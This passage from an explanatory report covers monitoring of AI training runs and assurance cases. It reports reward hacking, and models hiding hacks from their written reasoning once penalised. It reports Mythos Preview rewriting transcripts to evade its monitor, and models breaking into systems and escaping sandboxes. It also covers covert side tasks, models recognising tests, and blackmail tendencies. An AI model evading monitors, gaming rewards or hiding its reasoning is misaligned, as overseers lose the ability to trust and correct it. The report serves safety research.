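The uncertainty in the 90% figure also depends heavily on how many hacks Anthropic tried, and Anthropic does not state that number. The 95% confidence interval would be 68% to 99% for 18 out of 20 hacks, and 85% to 94% for 180 out of 200. Neither interval accounts for hacks that nobody has thought of. An adversarial stress test by Anthropic also showed that detection becomes less dependable against determined attempts at disguise.

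Even when a monitor works, people can misjudge what it finds. Anthropic's monitoring had shown some reward hacking loosely similar to the reckless behaviour that Mythos Preview later displayed inside the company. Staff were somewhat concerned but could not tell how the hacking would carry over to real use, and they underestimated the risk when they first deployed the model internally.

### How much an empty result rules out

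Suppose a run has a million episodes and the monitor reads a random 5% of them. Assume that it flags a bad episode 90% of the time. The expected number of detections is

$$m = N p s r$$

where $N$ is the number of episodes, $p$ the rate of the behaviour, $s$ the share of episodes sampled and $r$ the recall. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 episodes happens about 100 times in the run. The monitor reads about 5 of these and flags 4.5 on average. The chance of no detections at all is roughly $e^{-m}$, or about 1%, so an empty result would be strong evidence against a behaviour this common.

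At a rate of 1 in 100,000, $m$ is only 0.45 and there is a 64% chance that the monitor flags nothing, so an empty result is weak evidence that the rate is lower. If there are no detections, the developer can rule out rates above $3/(Nsr)$ with 95% confidence, which is about 1 in 15,000 here. Reading every episode would lower this limit to 1 in 300,000.

Anthropic's 90% is the share of *kinds* of hack that the monitor flagged often enough, which is different from the $r$ in this formula. A kind could count as detected even if the monitor missed many individual episodes, and for the kinds it missed, $r$ may be very low. If $r$ were 10%, finding no hacks in the same number of episodes would rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,700. If $r$ were zero, reading more episodes with the same monitor would not help.

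The sample also has to be random across the whole run. If all 100 bad episodes come from one environment and the developer monitors only 5% of the environments, the developer has a 95% chance of seeing none of the bad episodes.

False alarms reduce recall indirectly, because a reviewer who has just dismissed dozens of them may dismiss a real detection too. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless episodes, the 50,000 episodes it reads produce about 50 false alarms alongside the 4.5 real detections. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correctly flagged environments as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training for longer. Automatic filters can also discard real detections. thezvi notes that the second stage of Anthropic's monitoring of internal use cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the true positives.

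A report of no detections is hard to interpret without knowing which episodes the monitor could have read, because some may be missing from the search. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases of its models breaking into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts from its tests, and only afterwards. It began the investigation that found these cases only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a sandbox.

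### Scanning internal features

A monitor that reads text can miss anything the model doesn't write down, so developers can also record the model's activations during a sample of episodes and measure features associated with concepts such as deception or graders. They can plot how often these features are strongly active as training proceeds, and read the episodes where the features are most active.

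Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview covers a large-scale scan of activations from reinforcement learning and a study of the model's unstated awareness of graders. The blogger akulakov describes an example from the card in which a tool that translates activations into text produced "the grader likely checks Open XML restrictions", while the model's written reasoning contained nothing similar. akulakov concludes that the model was reasoning about deception and left no visible record. This phrase is not enough to support that conclusion, because a model can consider how its work will be checked without intending to deceive the checker, and the translation may be wrong. A developer could test the suspicion by changing what the grader checks, telling the model, and seeing whether its solution changes.

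Scans like this are most useful for choosing which episodes to read closely, since developers rarely know a feature's recall.

### When the reward depends on the reasoning

Training can also damage the evidence that monitors rely on. If the reward depends on the written reasoning, a model that takes shortcuts can get a higher reward just by no longer mentioning them.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident of this kind at Google, where a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the problem in a small run that was not part of any production model. A passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reports that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%.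 The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

A developer who counted suspicious phrases would have seen a large improvement while the hacking got worse. If the 26% rise reflects the true number of hacks, the number of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled. Mentions of hacking stayed about constant in a comparable run where the reward did not depend on the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions, though this compares only two runs.

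Such a fault also makes earlier recall estimates outdated. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the hacks that a model discusses openly and 40% of the silent ones. With Google's figures, its overall recall would fall from 89% to 75% during the run, without any change to the monitor.

Reasoning can become misleading without a fault like this. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, compared two runs in which models learned to hack. One was trained with a KL penalty, which discourages a model's outputs from moving far from those of the original model, and its reasoning was misleading when it hacked. The model trained without the penalty reasoned openly about what it was doing. This is possibly because the original model would rarely have written down a plan to cheat, so the penalty discouraged such text. Soligo and colleagues found that KL penalties can also limit the spread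 of emergent misalignment, so a developer may have to accept a trade-off between limiting that spread and keeping the model's reasoning open.

### Anthropic's exposed reasoning

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let reward code see the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes were all in three areas: operating graphical interfaces, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In some cases the reward code included preference models, which score a response by how good it seems, so they could have rewarded reasoning for seeming good.

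Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 has new estimates, which thezvi quotes:

| Model | Episodes with exposed reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The 2.7% figure is for two later models and does not replace the 8%. The new figure for Mythos Preview is 5.1%, which may be lower partly because it counts only episodes that Anthropic went on to train on. A news item on Webull says that the 2.7% is a lower bound and that new controls are meant to bring the rate below 0.1%. Anthropic acknowledges that it had believed almost all the leaks were gone, then found more.

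It is uncertain how much harm the error did. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In episodes with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, so this result alone can't show how much of the increase came from the error. In April, Anthropic did not know whether the error had affected the model's reasoning. By August, according to thezvi, it believed that the error had substantially reduced how well monitors could rely on that reasoning, though it saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful.

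*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the safety research group Redwood Research, is less concerned with the damage to this model than with how the error could last so long. It points out that a separate error had already exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's episodes, and argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process then. If a company cannot reliably carry out this part of its plan, outsiders have less reason to trust its safety assessments when the stakes are higher.

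Redwood proposes two checks for whether the model's reasoning is leaking into the reward code. The simpler is to read 100 random inputs to that code. If 8% of inputs contain reasoning, the chance of missing them all is about 0.02%, but if only 0.27% do, reading 100 would reveal the leak just 24% of the time. The other check changes the reasoning in an episode, keeps everything else the same and computes the reward again. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the code must be using the reasoning. This second check seems better, since software can run it on every environment before training. Redwood guesses that a reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up, though it acknowledges that it is speculating about how another organisation works internally.

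Anthropic claims only that complicated step-by-step thinking about a topic should show up in a model's written reasoning, because the model can do only limited thinking without writing. It does not claim that this reasoning is complete or accurate, or that reading it reliably reveals harmful intent. In one test, replacing the reasoning with a paraphrase did not make Mythos Preview worse at mathematics, which suggests that its choice of words did not carry hidden information useful for the task. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about hidden plans, but it doesn't address Redwood's criticism of the process. Redwood acknowledges that Anthropic's risk assessment relies little on readable reasoning, and praises the company for disclosing the errors. It also suspects that the errors are not the main reason Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do.

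OpenAI has since found the same kind of fault in its own training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* explains that OpenAI built a system to detect the fault automatically, then scanned past runs and found that graders had seen the reasoning of several recent models.

### Pauses and repairs in 2026

By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the software that runs them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and returned them to training only after repairing and reviewing them again. Rewards and environments must now follow a common specification, with technical safeguards against exposing the model's reasoning.

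After the July incidents, Anthropic also paused unreleased models' higher-risk training environments for several weeks. For its security tests, it built a classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape the test environment, blocks the action and alerts a person. It added a similar classifier to the paused environments, modified so that training would not reward the model for evading it. By the end of August, most training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still paused pending a manual review or an updated classifier.

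Anthropic suspects that its work on environments prevented more severe incidents. The 80-environment experiment makes this plausible, but it compares ordinary models with one trained entirely on flawed environments. To estimate the checks' effect, Anthropic would need a reference run with the mixture of environments it would have used without the checks.

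## Testing checkpoints and acting on the results

Monitoring training episodes shows what a model does in its training tasks. To find out how it behaves elsewhere, developers run the same behavioural tests on successive checkpoints. They can then see roughly when a behaviour appeared and respond before training ends. But once a test result has influenced training, later results on that test are weaker evidence about the model.

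### Which tests, and how often

During training on human preferences, the reward and the KL divergence from the original model can both look fine while people like the model's responses less and less. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) warns that developers often omit the separate quality test that would reveal this, or run it too late, on only the final checkpoint.

It makes sense to run a short set of tests at regular intervals and a longer set at the end of each training stage. For the customer-service assistant, the short set could contain 200 requests for another customer's details and 200 ordinary questions, which would catch a model that passes the first 200 by refusing everything. The longer set could add capability tests and open-ended audits, in which a person or another model probes for bad behaviour that nobody listed in advance.

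How often to test depends on how quickly behaviour can change. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned several models on insecure code for 40 steps and tested checkpoints every few steps. In the seven runs that became misaligned, the last clean checkpoint ranged from step 8 to step 36. For one model it was step 24 with one random seed and step 12 with another, so a developer can't assume a stopping point from an earlier run will be safe again.

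In a long training run, it helps to save more checkpoints than are tested. If 15 untested checkpoints lie between a good result and a bad one, repeatedly testing the middle checkpoint of the remaining interval finds the first bad one in four tests. This works only if the bad behaviour persisted once it appeared.

Some events justify an extra test, such as new data, a changed reward, a restart after a loss spike, a rise in flagged episodes or staff starting to use the model. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour period of alignment testing before making the model available in its internal agent tools. But Anthropic reports that complex internal use, not its evaluations, revealed the most concerning behaviour in the early pilot.

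The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers of general-purpose AI models can choose to sign, treats evaluation as part of a model's whole lifecycle. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarises the schedule as lighter evaluations at trigger points and a full risk assessment before release. Developers set their own limits on acceptable risk, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that they must set them in advance, which prevents them from loosening the limits just before release.

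### Telling a passing peak from a lasting shift

Suppose the assistant normally fails on 2% of the requests for personal details, so 200 prompts produce about 4 failures. The developer sets an alarm to go off at 9 failures. A checkpoint will reach 9 failures about 2% of the time by chance alone, so the chance of at least one false alarm over 50 checkpoints is 64%.

After an alarm, the developer should immediately test the same checkpoint on 200 fresh prompts. If an alarm counts only when this second test also finds 9 or more failures, the chance of a false alarm over the 50 checkpoints drops to about 2%. A checkpoint whose failure rate has risen to 6% will still fail both tests about 73% of the time. The second test rules out most false alarms caused by the choice of prompts, but it can't show whether a change in the model lasts. For that, the developer has to test the next checkpoint or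 two and compare them with the same steps of a reference run, if there is one.

When the possible harm is severe, waiting for several more checkpoints may be unwise. The developer can instead pause the run during the retest, which usually takes much less time than the training it might save.

### Forecasting from earlier checkpoints

A developer would prefer to know about a problem before it shows in behaviour. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-weight coding model on a reward from incomplete tests that left three known ways to cheat. At each checkpoint, they showed the model the same set of cheating solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Two other models graded the answers. The warning score was the share of solutions on which the coding model did well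 on all three questions.

The score passed 0.35 around step 124. Sustained cheating, defined as a rate of at least 25% at two evaluations in a row, began around step 164. Among checkpoints that cheated less than 5% of the time, the cheating rate 20 steps later was about 5% for those with low scores and 37% for those with high scores. The score therefore contained information that the current cheating rate did not. However, the researchers chose the 0.35 threshold to describe runs they had already seen. The method also needs examples of the cheating in advance, which developers can't write if they don't know about the flaw in the tests.

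The research group EleutherAI tried to forecast which exploits a model would learn. It started the model's responses with reasoning that led towards an exploit, measured how often the exploit followed, and corrected that rate for how unlikely the model was to write the reasoning by itself. Early in training, the estimated rates were too low by orders of magnitude, but their trend perfectly separated the exploits that emerged later from those that didn't. EleutherAI says the method still needs testing in real reinforcement learning runs.

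Barez and colleagues cite a model that predicts future reward hacking with a ROC-AUC of 0.82, meaning that it ranks a random case of hacking above a random case without hacking 82% of the time. The figure comes from *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026), a study of language models about the size of GPT-2. Abahana compared responses to the same 64 prompts at successive checkpoints of several runs, which gave 1,920 before-and-after pairs. A pair counted as reward hacking if the learned reward rose while a helpfulness score from Claude fell at all. This happened in 127 pairs (6.6%). Abahana then trained a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, on 70% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. The model used only measurements from the earlier checkpoint, such as the reward, the helpfulness scores and the length and variety of the response.

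The reported precision and recall imply that the predictor flagged about 180 of the 576 test pairs, of which about 30 were hacking, and missed 8 other hacking pairs. Abahana recommends it for "triage, not certification", because hacking is rare and confined to particular prompts, which limits the precision. The random split also put the same prompts and training runs in both the data used to fit the predictor and the test data, so the result doesn't show how well the predictor would work on new prompts or runs.

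The predictor may also have been picking up noise in the scores. Its strongest signal was a high earlier helpfulness score, and a low earlier reward also raised the predicted risk. When scores are noisy, an unusually high one tends to fall next time and an unusually low one tends to rise. Helpfulness would then fall while reward rose, which would look like reward hacking even if the model hadn't changed. Among the 448 pairs where both scores moved, the four combinations of up and down were about equally common (100, 127, 99 and 122), as they would be by chance. The 0.82 is therefore weak evidence that anyone can forecast reward hacking in a large model.

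As with the local learning coefficient, nearly all the evidence for early warnings is retrospective, according to Barez and colleagues. A developer who wants to rely on such warnings should write down each forecast before testing the next checkpoint, and count the misses and false alarms.

### Responding to a bad reading

Barez and colleagues describe an intervention loop in which the developer decides in advance what range is acceptable for a monitored quantity and how to respond if it leaves that range. When it does, the developer intervenes and then tests again. No published system does all of this at scale. After a confirmed bad result, the developer's main choices are to stop training, roll back to an earlier checkpoint, repair the cause, add data, or accept the result and record why.

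Stopping means using the last good checkpoint, which takes no extra training and works well if the model has already learned most of the task. In five of the seven misaligned runs in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the last clean checkpoint had at least 90% of the final checkpoint's coding skill. But stopping doesn't fix the cause of the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a run in which the model learned to make its grader model accept wrong answers, so accuracy collapsed while the reward rose. Early stopping avoided the collapse but didn't fix the grader. Including known correct answers for 1% of the prompts stabilised training.

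Rolling back discards some training and resumes from an earlier checkpoint, ideally after removing the cause. Beigi and colleagues provide a good reason to roll back instead of continuing from the bad checkpoint. When their model was cheating at a rate of 40%, they switched to a reward based on the complete tests. The rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the warning score barely changed. After 80 steps they restored the flawed tests, and sustained cheating returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 from the start of training. The repaired model rarely cheated but had retained the ability to do so. This also suggests rolling back to before the warning score rose, not just to before the cheating became visible. However, they didn't test a rollback, and knowing how a test can fail is not harmful in itself.

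If a faulty reward or environment caused the behaviour, it is usually right to repair the fault, because otherwise the model will probably learn the behaviour again. The repair has to be complete. When Beigi and colleagues blocked two of the three ways to cheat, the model shifted to the third, which accounted for 85% to 91% of the cheating in each run.

Adding data suits simple problems, such as a model refusing too many harmless requests, but the model may learn the right answers for the situations in the test and little else. Anthropic took several precautions when it added environments to discourage Mythos Preview from escalating its own privileges and taking destructive shortcuts. It made the environments different from its evaluations and did not adjust them in response to evaluation results. It rewarded the model only for avoiding the bad behaviour, because also rewarding it for finishing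 the task might have encouraged it to misbehave more covertly. In some environments, the misbehaviour had already happened, and the model had to admit it and avoid making things worse.

Accepting a bad result can be reasonable if the harm is small, other safeguards limit it, or nobody understands the cause well enough to fix it. Anthropic deliberately left some issues, including whistleblowing, unfixed for the last reason. A poorly understood fix might hide a behaviour from tests that can currently detect it. The developer should record the failure rate, the reason for accepting it and what would lead them to reconsider, so that outsiders can later review the decision.

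### Why acting on a test weakens it

Even choosing between checkpoints distorts a test result. Suppose ten checkpoints all fail 2% of the time, and the developer tests each on 200 prompts. The chance that a given checkpoint has at most one failure, an observed rate of 0.5% or less, is

$$0.98^{200} + 200 \times 0.02 \times 0.98^{199} \approx 0.089$$

If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten does this well is $1 - (1 - 0.089)^{10}$, or about 61%. The best-scoring checkpoint's measured failure rate averages about 0.65%, a third of the true rate, so a developer who reported it as the checkpoint's actual failure rate would understate the true rate.

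Testing the chosen checkpoint on new prompts would reveal the mistake. On 2,000 new prompts, it would fail about 40 times, whereas a model with a true failure rate of 0.5% would fail about 10 times. Another 200 prompts would be less conclusive, because a model with a true failure rate of 0.5% would have about a 26% chance of failing two or more times. In practice, neighbouring checkpoints tend to fail on the same prompts, which makes the selection effect smaller. But if the original prompts happen to be easy, every checkpoint looks too good, and testing on new prompts corrects for that as well.

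Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The loss of reliability depends on how they use it. Suppose one in five training recipes would produce a sound model, and a test passes 90% of sound models and 10% of unsound ones. If a developer tries recipes at random, discards every model that fails and keeps the first that passes, that model is sound with probability $0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08)$, or about 69%. If the developer instead trains each model on the test until it passes, unsound models pass too, and the probability falls back towards 20%. Fresh prompts of the same kind might not reveal this, because the model may have learned to handle only that kind of prompt.

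Most repairs fall between these extremes. Staff read the failures, change the data and try again. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) warns that this kind of repeated safety training can overfit to the tests that found the failures, and might teach a model to hide its misalignment. It proposes predicting failures from the training data, so that developers can revise the data before they train a misaligned model. Developers would then iterate at an earlier stage, but they could still overfit to the measure they use as a target. When the researchers used their predictions to edit real post-training data, misalignment often fell on a multiple-choice test, but it was unclear whether the models' actual behaviour improved.

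### Tuning a model until it passes

A critic of Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 took this argument further. If a developer runs the same evaluations on many snapshots, uses the results to guide training and releases the model once most of them pass, the released model is certain to pass most of them, so the results are poor evidence that it is aligned. The published results would look much the same if the model had learned the tested cases as exceptions, was the one snapshot that happened to pass, or was deceptive and had recognised the tests.

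Anthropic staff replied that this did not accurately describe their process. They said they had not tuned the model heavily against the alignment assessment, which also changed as testers found new ways to provoke the model. They thought a deceptive model would probably have revealed its deception in some earlier snapshot. But they acknowledged that they had not reserved any evaluation for the end.

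Old checkpoint results are worth keeping because a model has to learn to deceive before it can do so reliably. This becomes less reassuring as models get better at recognising tests. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models could reliably tell alignment evaluations from ordinary use when asked to, even after the institute made the test environments more realistic.

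### Holding monitors out of training

By April 2026, Anthropic was describing a stricter separation, modelled on the way machine-learning researchers divide data into training, validation and test sets:

- The training monitors, audits and monitors of deployed models serve as the test set. Nobody trains the model against them or uses them to compare possible fixes.
- When one of them finds a problem, staff build a small fixed evaluation that recreates it. This is the validation set, and they use it to compare fixes.
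- The training data for the fix comes from a third source, different from both.

For example, an audit might find that the assistant reads out account details to callers who claim to be the customer's spouse. The team would write 100 prompts that recreate this, and train the assistant on examples about confidentiality in other settings, such as medical records or staff rosters. If the assistant then does better on the 100 prompts, the fix has generalised beyond its training data. A new audit then shows whether the assistant also protects details from callers with other excuses. Anthropic applied the same principle to its models' tendency to resort to blackmail in some tests. The fix took several months and used training data very different from the evaluation.

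This addresses the worry that a model has memorised the test cases, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about repeated attempts, because the held-out monitors still influence training when staff use their results to decide whether to start another round of repair. Suppose a flaw survives every repair in a slightly different form, and the monitors miss each form 10% of the time. The chance that they have missed it at least once is 41% after five rounds and 65% after ten. If the developer stops at the first clean result, the flaw remains in the released model. In its account, Anthropic doesn't state how many rounds its fixes took.

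Anthropic's stress test of its training monitor suggests how much repeated feedback can help a flaw escape detection. Mythos Preview rewrote transcripts of reward hacks to make them harder to detect. After one attempt, the monitor still detected every hack often enough for it to count as a severe issue. After up to 50 attempts, during which the model could read the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the hacks fell below that level. Anthropic considers the test unrealistically adversarial because it doesn't train against the monitor, but its staff do see the monitor's findings and make repairs based on them.

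The separation can also fail by accident. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, claimed little risk from contamination or Goodhart's law. Two months later, the company disclosed that the leak of reasoning to reward code had affected that model too. Redwood Research argues that developers can accidentally put training pressure on something they meant to hold out in many ways, and that the evaluations can then be badly misleading. A policy of holding monitors out therefore needs checks that it was followed.

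The separation between audits and training also does not last from one model to the next. Staff who learn from an audit of one model will design the next model's training with that audit in mind, even if they never train on it. After several generations, an audit that has hardly changed may mostly measure how well the company has learned to pass it.

A developer can slow this process by counting the rounds of repair and treating any test that has prompted a repair as part of the validation set. The developer should then replace that test with new ones, preferably written by people who did not work on the fix. The developer should also reserve one test for the final checkpoint and decide beforehand what happens if the model fails, because repairing the model and running that test again would make it part of the validation set too.

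## Recording the evidence in the assurance case

A measurement from a training run becomes evidence when someone states which claim it supports and why. A log entry such as "zero failures in 3,000 prompts" leaves out both, along with other details a reader needs: what counted as a failure, which checkpoint the team tested and where the prompts came from. Safety engineers have standard notations for setting out this reasoning, and AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on machine learning, applies one of them to model training.

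### Two notations

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) presents an assurance case as a tree. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe its main elements:

- A goal is a claim, such as "the assistant does not give out card numbers".
- A strategy explains how a goal breaks down into smaller goals.
- A solution is a reference to evidence, such as a test report.
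- Context sets the scope, for example which users and languages the goal covers.
- An assumption is something the argument relies on without proving it.
- A justification explains why a strategy or result is good enough.

The tree is complete when every goal at the bottom has a solution. Feakins and colleagues point out that a solution refers to data or results and isn't a claim. "The testing was thorough" is a claim, so it is a goal and needs its own evidence.

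In Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), an argument connects each claim to smaller claims or to evidence. A careful CAE case also gives a side warrant at each step, which explains why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) say in *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* that the two notations differ mainly in the names of their elements, so the choice between them matters little here.

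Engineers often reuse the structure of an argument as a pattern, with blanks for the details of each system. Patterns save work and spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't apply can be dangerous.

### The model-learning stage of AMLAS

AMLAS has six stages, which cover scope, safety requirements, data, model learning, verification and deployment. Training-time diagnostics belong mostly in model learning, for which Hawkins and colleagues set out three activities:

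1. Create the model. Developers choose a type of model and tune its settings, which usually produces many candidates. They keep a development log that justifies every key decision, including the choice of software, and records how each decision affects performance or robustness.
2. Test the candidates on internal test data that played no part in creating them, and select the one that best balances the requirements. If none is good enough, the developers return to the data or the requirements.
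3. Complete the argument pattern, using the log and the test results as evidence.

The pattern's top claim is that the model's development was sufficient. Four claims below it need evidence. Most of the diagnostics in the last column aren't in the guidance, but they would fit where the table lists them.

| Claim in the pattern | Evidence AMLAS requires | Diagnostics that could support it |
|---|---|---|
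| The selected model meets the safety requirements on internal test data | Internal test results | Behavioural tests on checkpoints |
| The type of model is appropriate | Development log | Few, since developers usually decide this before training |
| The model's parameters are appropriate | Development log | Loss, gradient and update curves, and repeated runs |
| The development process is appropriate | Development log | Code checks, checkpoint comparisons, data attribution and training monitors |

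Three of the four claims rest on the development log, which can consist largely of the developers' reasons for their choices. Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stage with a self-driving car's road-sign detector. The developers start from the weights of a model trained for an autonomous truck because they expect the two vehicles to encounter similar scenes, and they record this reason in the log. The reason is sensible but untested. A reference run from different starting weights would show whether the truck's weights had made the detector worse at recognising some signs. Diagnostics are most useful in AMLAS for replacing such expectations in the log with measurements.

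Verification is a separate stage, and the people who develop the model should not see its data. A test reserved for the final checkpoint is part of verification, but any test that has already prompted a repair should be grouped with the internal test data. Paterson and colleagues add that verification data tends to over-represent difficult cases. This helps find failures, but the failure rate on such data doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use.

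AMLAS fits a road-sign detector better than a general-purpose language model. Paterson and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with traditional machine learning, and the original guidance focuses on supervised learning from a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training data, so checking a dataset before training can't cover everything the model learns from. A general-purpose model also has no complete list of safety requirements to test against. The pattern is still useful for a narrow claim about one behaviour.

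### What one record should hold

Other people can check a diagnostic only if the development log records more than a decision and a reason. The table shows a record for an invented example. The customer-service company has fine-tuned its assistant on new transcripts and wants to know whether the assistant has become more likely to give out another customer's payment card number, a rarer and more serious failure than disclosing an address. The record covers a comparison of the new model's outputs with those of reference runs.

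| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim served | The assistant gives out card numbers in response to at most 0.1% of requests from set P |
| Process change | 4,000 new transcripts replaced 4,000 old ones |
| Code and data versions | Training code 3.2, transcript set 14, request set P version 1 |
| Checkpoints compared | Final checkpoint of the changed run and of five reference runs, with a fingerprint of each file |
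| Tool and version | In-house comparison script 1.4 |
| Settings | 3,000 requests, replies from both models in each pair, KL of changed relative to reference, final scores in 32-bit arithmetic |
| Noise floor | Mean KL of 0.004 to 0.006 nats per token between pairs of reference runs |
| Threshold, and when the team set it | 0.008 nats, set on 2 March, before the changed run began |
| Result | Mean KL of 0.005 nats, and no single comparison above 0.006 |
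| Failed or missing checks | The first attempt crashed after 1,900 requests, and staff repeated the whole comparison. They did not compare replies longer than 2,000 tokens |
| Decision taken | Proceed to the release test |
| Reviewer | An engineer with experience of language-model testing who did not work on the fine-tuning |

The entry on failed and missing checks is easy to leave out. If the team had tried four sets of settings and recorded only the one that passed, the result would look just as good but be much weaker evidence. The threshold's date shows that the team set it in advance.

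Software can fill in much of this automatically. Jöckel and colleagues built pyAC, which lets data scientists write parts of an assurance case in the notebooks where they already run their analyses. Each claim links to the code that produces its evidence, and the notebook stores the versions of the model and data. An assessor can read a summary or rerun the steps. They demonstrated pyAC by finding wrong labels in traffic-sign images, but did not measure whether it saves time or catches mistakes. Automatic records would probably help most with versions and settings, which people often copy incorrectly, but a person still has to write down why the result supports the claim.

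### A worked argument

The company's full argument, with the GSN elements written out as text, could look like this:

- **G1, goal.** After fine-tuning on the new transcripts, the assistant gives out another customer's card number in response to at most 0.1% of requests from set P.
- **C1, context.** Set P consists of English-language chat requests for another customer's payment details, which staff sampled at random from last year's conversations. The test uses the live service's instructions and settings, with made-up accounts and card numbers.
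- **S1, strategy.** Measure the rate directly, then check that the new data did not shift the outputs unusually and that the measurement concerns the right model.
- **G2, goal.** The rate is at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence.
  - **Sn1, solution.** The test report, with no card numbers given out in 3,000 trials.
  - **A1, assumption.** The trials are independent, and the detector recognises every card number.
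- **G3, goal.** The new data changed the outputs on these requests about as much as a new random seed would.
  - **Sn2, solution.** The record of the output comparison.
- **G4, goal.** The training and the test used the intended code, data and weights.
  - **Sn3, solution.** A report of code checks with no failures, and a match between the fingerprints of the tested and released weights.
- **J1, justification.** A confidence of 95% is enough because a separate filter also looks for card numbers before a reply reaches the customer.

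The 0.1% comes from asking which rates are compatible with seeing no cases. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no cases in 3,000 independent trials is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.0998\%$$

This leaves almost no margin. A single case would have raised the limit to about 0.158%, and the claim would have failed.

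The claim could also be true even if the new transcripts had an effect. If they had raised the rate from 0.001% to 0.05%, a fiftyfold increase, the rate would still be below 0.1%, and 3,000 trials would have produced no cases 22% of the time. The output comparison makes a broad shift less likely, but an average over thousands of replies could miss a change this rare. Whether 0.1% is acceptable is a separate question. If the company received 20,000 such requests a year, that rate would mean about 20 disclosures before the filter.

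### Attaching defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it. The company could attach six to this argument:

| Defeater | Evidence that answers it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Many of the 3,000 requests are near-copies of each other | Each request came from a different conversation, and staff replaced near-duplicates before the test | Answered |
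| The detector misses some card numbers | It found all 200 card numbers that staff planted in replies, including numbers in words or split across sentences | Partly answered |
| Staff tested the wrong weights, or the code was faulty | Matching fingerprints, and code checks with no failures | Answered for the faults that the checks cover |
| The team chose this checkpoint because it did well on these requests | The log shows that the team chose the checkpoint before drawing the requests | Answered |
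| The assistant recognises the test and behaves better than usual | The test copied the live service's instructions and format | Open |
| Real users ask in ways that set P does not include | None, since the claim covers only set P | Open for any wider claim |

Near-copies among the requests would have made the test much weaker evidence. If the 3,000 requests had been variations on 60 templates, and the assistant treated all variations of a template alike, the test would have amounted to 60 trials and the upper limit would have been 4.9%.

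The detector causes a smaller problem, but one that still invalidates the claim. Finding 200 out of 200 planted numbers shows, with 95% confidence, that the detector catches at least 98.5% of numbers like these. Dividing 0.0998% by 0.985 gives 0.101%, just above the limit. The 0.0998% and 98.5% figures also each have a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined confidence could be as low as 90%. The company could require 97.5% confidence for each step, which would take about 3,760 trials without a case. Otherwise it should state a slightly higher limit. The evidence here supports "about 0.1%" but falls slightly short of supporting "at most 0.1% with 95% confidence".

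The two open defeaters limit how the company can use the result. Copying the live format makes the test harder to recognise but can't prove that the assistant didn't recognise it. The company would also need separate evidence about attackers and other languages before claiming that the live service is safe.

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form for this information. They reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater. Their card includes the affected claim, the rationale, the reviewers' expertise, the event that triggers the problem, the remaining risk and the status. It also has space for the limits of any fix, which the short table above leaves out.

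One of their examples concerns a drone that must detect nearby aircraft. Its developers assumed that combining several sensors would compensate for errors in any one of them, but when the sensors were badly calibrated, combining them amplified the errors they shared. This happened in 15 of 100 test missions. The proposed fix keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun, but it isn't available on every aircraft, so the defeater stays open. The same mistake is possible with training diagnostics, where three monitors built from the same language model may seem to confirm each other when they all miss the same problem.

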